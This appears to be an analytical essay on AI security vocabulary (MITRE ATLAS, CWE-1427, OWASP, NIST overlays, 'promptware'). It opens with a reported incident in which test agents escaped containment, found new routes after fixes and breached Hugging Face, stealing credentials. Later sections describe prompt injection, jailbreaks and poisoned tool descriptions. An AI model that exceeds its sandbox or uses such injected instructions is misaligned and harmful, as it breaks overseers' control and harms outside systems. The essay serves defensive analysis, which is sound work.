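Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June an alarm led staff to unusual activity by ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

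Many industrial accidents have a similar history. Before a seal failed and the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had seen damage to the same type of seal on earlier flights. Accident investigators look beyond whoever made the last mistake and ask what the organisation knew and which precautions failed. This approach suits the Hugging Face case because it holds the company responsible without requiring that anyone intended the harm. METR has called for such independent investigations. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause.

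The accident comparison doesn't predict that agents will look for another route when one is closed. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found by 6 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again by a different route. Safety engineers mostly plan for failures that don't react to countermeasures, such as a gas leak that an operator can stop by closing a valve. Planning for opponents who adapt is part of security engineering.

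The second claim, that the source of the actions is new, is therefore true in a narrow sense. Accidents cause harm that nobody intended, and criminals find another way when somebody blocks them, but none of the four precedents combines an unintended attack with an attacker that adapts in this way.

### Whether defenders need the distinction

During an intrusion, the victim hardly needs to know whether anyone intended it. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI publicly took responsibility. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) quotes the company's description of an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials and repair its software without knowing whose agents had broken in.

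Finding out took longer, and victims can't easily do it alone. Elastic lists some signs of an agent, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded, or following a skilled move with a malformed command. These signs help distinguish an agent from a person, but they don't show whether a criminal sent the agent. References to a benchmark in the logs are more revealing, though a criminal could plant them. In this case, the two companies compared evidence. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. The connection might have taken much longer to find if OpenAI hadn't noticed a separate problem on its own network the day before.

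When no human directs an attack, deterrence has to work on the company that runs the agents. Governments try to discourage hackers with prison sentences and sanctions, but an agent has no money or liberty to lose. Threatening to shut it down might not help either, since METR describes agents that accepted almost certain failure at their own tasks to get information for other agents. Penalties might make the company test more carefully, but they might also make it less willing to disclose what went wrong. METR acknowledges that its own report could similarly discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

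Prevention differs most from defence against criminals, because the company running the agents wants to stop unintended attacks and can change how the agents behave. OpenAI can retrain a model, remove impossible tasks from a test and monitor the agents' reasoning. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its commercial coding product reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed either claim.

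These measures do nothing against a criminal who runs a comparable model without them. A company in Hugging Face's position therefore needs the same defences whether or not a human directs the attack, while a company in OpenAI's position needs to take extra precautions. OpenAI found that its procedures didn't reflect this difference. It says such behaviour doesn't "always fit neatly" into its categories for safety or security incidents, and it is adding a procedure that involves the people who train the models as well as the security team.

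## Whether AI security needs its own vocabulary

OpenAI isn't alone in finding that its existing categories fit AI badly. People who work on AI security have three main answers to the problem:

- Create separate terms for AI. MITRE does this in ATLAS, and so do NIST, the US standards agency, in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and OWASP in its lists of risks for language models and agents.
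- Use the terms that already exist. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published the best-known short statement of this view in 2023.
- Keep the existing systems and add entries for AI where something is missing.

Some organisations use both AI-specific and general security vocabularies. MITRE, for example, publishes ATLAS for attacks on AI systems but has also added AI entries to ATT&CK and CWE. The choice of vocabulary matters because a team that looks up an attack under one name will find the remedies filed under that name and may miss those filed under another.

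### The case for separate terms

In its 2023 fact sheet, MITRE justified ATLAS by saying that AI exposes systems to attacks that go beyond traditional cyberattacks. The full argument has three premises: defenders act on attacks that have names, some attacks on AI have no name in the older catalogues, and those attacks need different defences.

The first premise is plausible, since teams organise their detection rules by technique number. The security company Zafran argues in *No CVE, No Problem* that a lack of identifiers for AI flaws slows the path from discovery to repair. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that shows how this can happen. Ray, a program for running AI workloads across many computers, let people submit jobs without checking whether they had permission. Security scans left out the missing check because people disputed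 whether it was a feature or a vulnerability. Over seven months, attackers exploited it to steal data and computing power, which cost users an estimated total of almost $1 billion.

A label clearly affected detection there, but it was an old one. CWE already had an entry for missing authorisation (CWE-862). A new AI term wouldn't have settled the dispute, which was over whether Ray's behaviour counted as a flaw at all.

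Companies pay outsiders bug bounties for reporting flaws. Naming a problem may get it into a bounty policy without getting anyone to accept responsibility for it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined AI vendors' policies and counted 14 mentions of prompt injection, 11 of jailbreaks, 10 of model extraction, 7 of data poisoning and 5 of inference attacks. More than 80% of the policies that mentioned model extraction, data poisoning or inference attacks accepted reports about them. But seven vendors excluded some AI flaws on the grounds that the "attack" was only the model behaving as expected.

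Neither example isolates the effect of vocabulary. With Ray and the bounty policies, the dispute over what to call the behaviour was also about who had to fix it. A proper test would give two groups of analysts the same incidents but different catalogues, then compare how quickly each found a working remedy.

The second premise, that the older catalogues lack names for some attacks, was stronger in 2023 than it is now. NIST's March 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025, separates predictive from generative AI and sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. It gives researchers agreed meanings for terms such as evasion and poisoning. OWASP's 2025 list for language models has ten risks, starting with prompt injection, and in December 2025 OWASP published another ten for agents. These lists are meant to make developers aware of problems, so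 they mix attacks, such as prompt injection, with flaws and with consequences, such as misinformation.

The older catalogues have since filled some of the gaps. ATT&CK has had entries for both forms of prompt injection since October 2026, and CWE has one for systems that mishandle adversarial examples (CWE-1039). ATT&CK still lacks entries for some attacks, such as membership inference.

The third premise, that the defences differ, holds for only part of what the separate catalogues cover. Adversarial examples and prompt injection need different defences, but ATLAS also covers stolen passwords and malicious model files, against which conventional defences work.

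Separate catalogues also need constant work to keep them aligned. Colter and colleagues said in 2024 that MITRE would update ATLAS whenever it released a new version of ATT&CK. But the July 2026 ATLAS data file still listed Defense Evasion as a single tactic, three months after MITRE had split it in ATT&CK. If MITRE can't always keep two of its own catalogues aligned, an ordinary company that tries to follow both will probably struggle too.

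### The case for existing terms

The opposing argument also has three premises: AI is software, most of its failures are ordinary software failures, and new terms divide teams and hide existing remedies.

CISA's 2023 statement, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, is about the first premise. In it, Lai and Spring complained of "mysticism" in discussions of AI and called AI simply a type of software system. They concluded that its makers must treat customers' security as a core business requirement throughout a product's life and sell products that are secure with little or no configuration. Spring still seems to regard AI as software. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* cites his talk "AI Systems Are Software Systems" from the programme of VulnCon 2026, a conference on vulnerabilities.

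A model runs on ordinary computers, and its maker is as responsible for it as for any other product, but that doesn't show that the old terms are enough. When a model misreads a stop sign, nobody can find a faulty line of code and correct it. Lai and Spring's argument is mainly about who has to act, and a company can accept it and still need a new word for what went wrong.

The second premise has better support. In October 2025 a working group on AI told the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the numbering of individual flaws, that most issues arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, published in April 2026, shows the same pattern. It contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then listed in CWE. Four are specific to AI, and the other 13 are general ones such as missing authorisation, command injection and server-side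 request forgery.

That 76% is a share of the kinds of weakness on a list, so it doesn't measure how often each occurs or how much harm it does. Counts of CVE records may instead be skewed by the rules for what gets a CVE. The chip company NVIDIA states its position in the title of *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. If the CVE programme follows that rule, most recorded flaws will be in frameworks and apps because of the rule. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorts the AI-related records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI. Such a study shows what the programme records, but it can't count attacks that nobody submits or that the programme turns away.

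The third premise has at least one good example. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for a language model that has more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. MITRE lists this as another name for Execution with Unnecessary Privileges (CWE-250), a problem that security engineers have long solved by giving each program only the permissions it needs. If a tester reports "excessive agency" in a company's support assistant, the report might go to the people who tune the model, and they might try to make it more cautious. The security team could have removed the assistant's access to the payment system in an afternoon.

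MITRE has made it easier to find links between AI terms and established security weaknesses. Its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists "pickling" as another name for unsafe deserialisation, so a developer worried about model files can find the general advice. Cisco, which owns a company that helped to lead CWE's working group on AI, reports that MITRE has also added AI examples to old entries such as SQL injection and path traversal. These links let developers use the new terms to find the old remedies, but they can do harm when the old remedies don't work.

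### Adding entries to the old systems

The argument for extending the old systems rests on two premises. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that companies already depend on the old identifiers in their software, contracts and procedures. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a system for reporting AI flaws, notes that security researchers have spent three decades developing ways to report flaws to the companies that can fix them. The second premise, that AI fits into these systems without distortion, is less certain.

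CWE's entry for prompt injection is a good test of whether AI security needs its own vocabulary. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and MITRE published it that November as Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting. *CWE-1427* describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from telling users' input from the developer's instructions. MITRE placed the entry under Command Injection (CWE-77).

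MITRE's first example is an application that explains the difference between two CWE entries. A user is supposed to type two entry numbers, but an attacker adds a request for a pirate poem after the second. The developer can stop this attack completely by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits, because the application needs no other text. That fix wouldn't work for the email assistant discussed earlier, which has to read whatever people write.

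Yet MITRE rates sanitising users' input as highly effective in general. Sanitising does work against most command injection, but the rating is hard to reconcile with the NCSC's argument that filters can't rule out prompt injection. MITRE seems to have adopted the old remedy along with the old category. A developer who trusted the rating might buy a filter and give the assistant more access than is safe.

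CWE-1427 may not cover indirect prompt injection, the more serious form of the attack. MITRE notes that a different CWE might be needed for jailbreaking, or for prompts built from third-party sources that the developer shouldn't have trusted, as can happen in indirect attacks. EchoLeak was an indirect attack, and its official records use broader categories, although CWE-1427 was seven months old when Microsoft announced the flaw.

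Some people do use the new number. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 vulnerabilities under it in about August 2026. The latest was in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, where a prompt injection could bypass the step that asks for consent before the agent runs commands. The consent step is ordinary software, so Amazon could fix the flaw without making the model immune to injected text. The flaw affects versions before 0.8.0, so a company using the tools knows to install 0.8.0 or later.

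The number is less useful in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences. In September 2026, D3FEND's page on the weakness, MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, listed no related defensive or offensive techniques, which shows that a weakness can have a name for some time before anyone links a remedy to it.

CWE is still changing. In April, MITRE acknowledged that it was difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them, and it also listed three of the four AI-specific weaknesses among the general ones. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, can record the stages of AI development separately from those of ordinary software and can mark two weaknesses as overlapping. In September, MITRE announced a new group that combines its earlier efforts on particular kinds of technology, including AI.

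CVE is harder to extend because it numbers flaws in specific products. The programme published guidance on AI in February 2025. By October its working group had drafted a playbook covering unsafe model files and prompt injection, and the CVE Board was discussing how to publish it. Members also wanted clearer guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit. Meanwhile, AI companies set some of the rules themselves. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers for its own products. Its policy covers technical flaws that outsiders report and that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data.

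*FLARE-AI* points out that some flaws affect many models or providers at once, which makes the response harder to coordinate. If one jailbreak works on five companies' models, giving it five CVE numbers would hide the common cause, while giving it one would leave it unclear who has to do what. Conventional flaws in shared software cause similar problems, but the maintainers can usually fix the shared code. The five companies may have no code in common, so each would have to retrain its model or add its own filter.

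NIST is extending a catalogue of protective measures. Its publication SP 800-53 lists general security controls, such as restricting access and keeping logs, and an overlay adapts a selection of them to a particular kind of system. When NIST announced overlays for AI in *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, it said it would base them on existing resources and frameworks. They are to cover five situations:

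- using a language model as an assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- running a single agent
- running several agents together
- developing AI

The overlays will also draw on NIST's own taxonomy of attacks, so here a separate vocabulary helps to extend an old system. An engineer could look up "poisoning" in the taxonomy, then find in the overlay the familiar controls that protect the training data.

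Progress has been slow. The concept paper came out in August 2025, and the latest draft on the project's page is an outline for predictive AI from January 2026. NIST (2026) planned to include that material in two later reports. The most visible change since then is the project's new name, which does not affect the security controls. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST renamed the project on 20 October but did not change its earlier documents, so anyone looking for the overlays now has to search for both terms.

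### Promptware

Some researchers think even "prompt injection" is too closely tied to the past. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that it has become a catch-all for attacks that now resemble malware, since they can persist, spread and receive new orders. The group includes Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, and Ben Nassi, who has studied such attacks on AI assistants. They propose the word "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware, and keep "prompt injection" for the first of seven stages:

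| Stage | What happens | Closest ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | The attacker's text enters the prompt | Initial Access |
| Privilege Escalation | A jailbreak overcomes the model's refusals | Privilege Escalation |
| Reconnaissance | The injected prompt gathers information about its surroundings | Discovery |
| Persistence | The text stays in the assistant's memory or in documents it retrieves | Persistence |
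| Command and Control | The attacker sends further instructions | Command and Control |
| Lateral Movement | The attack reaches other applications or users | Lateral Movement |
| Actions on Objective | The attacker steals data or makes a payment, for example | Exfiltration or Impact |

The last column is a comparison from the tactics' definitions, not part of the proposal.

Brodt and colleagues first argue that the comparison with SQL injection understates the danger, because SQL injection usually affects a database while prompt injection can affect everything an application is allowed to do. This is a difference in consequences, and in their own comparison the two attacks have nearly the same root cause. SQL injection can also reach beyond the database if the server lets the database run system commands. Their argument is therefore a good reason to take prompt injection more seriously, but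 SQL injection remains a partial analogue.

Their second premise is that real attacks have become longer. They analysed 36 prominent studies and incidents and report that attacks grew from three stages to five over about three years. They count at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in their summary, but at least 15 in their introduction. Even the lower figure would show that such attacks are possible, but it is weaker evidence of how common they are, because a researcher who demonstrates a long and alarming attack is more likely to become prominent than one who repeats a simple one.

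They conclude that defenders should plan for every stage instead of relying on one filter at the point of entry. This is good advice, but it doesn't depend on the new term. Six of the seven stages share names with ATT&CK tactics, although the reconnaissance stage takes place after the attacker gets in, which ATT&CK calls Discovery. An analyst could record the whole attack with existing tactics and the new ATT&CK entries for prompt injection.

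The second stage also matches its conventional counterpart only loosely. In conventional security, privilege escalation gives an attacker permissions he didn't have, while a jailbreak gets a model to use abilities it already had. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge this difference and accept that an attacker can skip the stage if the model would perform the action in ordinary use. The stranger who wants the email assistant to forward invoices can skip it, because forwarding email is one of the assistant's normal functions.

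Brodt and colleagues worry that the SQL comparison makes developers expect a sufficiently accurate classifier to solve the problem. But "promptware" might encourage the same hope, because it recalls malware, and most people's first defence against malware is a scanner. Brodt and colleagues describe the stages as an aid to thinking rather than a rigid taxonomy. That modest proposal is easier to defend than the claim that promptware is a new class of malware.

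### A poisoned email tool

Suppose a company gives its AI agent a tool for sending email, and an outsider starts receiving a copy of every message. The attacker could have done this in two ways. He could have hidden an instruction in the tool's description, telling the agent to copy him in, or added a line to the tool's code that does so without the model's involvement. The four catalogues would probably record the two versions like this:

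| Catalogue | Hidden instruction in the description | Extra line in the code |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Definition and Instructions | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Implementation |
| OWASP's list for agents | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, and perhaps Agent Goal Hijack | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| CWE | Perhaps Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting (CWE-1427) | Embedded Malicious Code (CWE-506) |
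| ATT&CK | Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) |

ATLAS is the most helpful of the four for the hidden instruction. In it, MITRE explains that an agent may receive a fuller tool description than the user sees, so a reviewer needs to read the text that the model gets. A poisoned description can also change how the agent uses other, trusted tools, even if the agent never uses the poisoned one. An analyst with only ATT&CK's supply chain entry might disable the email tool's ability to send messages but leave its description in the prompt, where it could still do harm.

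OWASP's categories are broader and more useful before an attack, when someone is deciding which tools to allow. CWE is for the people who build the software. For the hidden instruction, CWE points to the agent's developer, who put an outsider's text into the prompt. But the description comes from a third party that the developer shouldn't have trusted, and this is one of the cases where MITRE thinks another CWE entry might be needed.

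The extra line of code has a full conventional analogue, and ATT&CK covers it well. The attacker wants the victim's messages and relies on people installing software from strangers, as in any attack with a malicious package. The usual defences of reviewing the code, checking each update and restricting where the tool can send data also work. The hidden instruction has only a partial analogue, because a scanner for malicious code won't detect a harmful English sentence. The term "promptware" would cover the hidden instruction but not the extra line, which doesn't exploit the model.

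So far, the maturity labels in MITRE ATLAS support using conventional security vocabulary for tool poisoning. Poisoning in the tool's code, which doesn't need to fool a model, is the only form MITRE marks as Realized, meaning that real attackers have used it. MITRE cites a report of a backdoored email tool on npm. It marks poisoning through a hidden instruction as only Demonstrated. A third form, in which the tool returns malicious instructions after the agent uses it, is marked as only Feasible.

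On balance, the case is stronger for extending the old systems. Existing terms fully cover the extra line of code, though the hidden instruction merits separate terms. A company that already uses ATT&CK can now record both without changing catalogues, but it still needs the details in ATLAS to know what to inspect. New entries in the old systems would be more useful if they explained where the old remedy stops working, which MITRE hasn't yet done clearly for CWE-1427.

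MITRE also limits its own new term, "tool poisoning". If neither a tool's description nor its operation is deceptive, but installing it puts an ordinary password stealer on the computer, MITRE says in ATLAS that "malicious package" or software supply-chain compromise may be a better description. "Malicious package" is also more useful to the affected company, because its security team will already have a procedure for such packages: find every computer with the package installed, remove the package and replace the stolen passwords.
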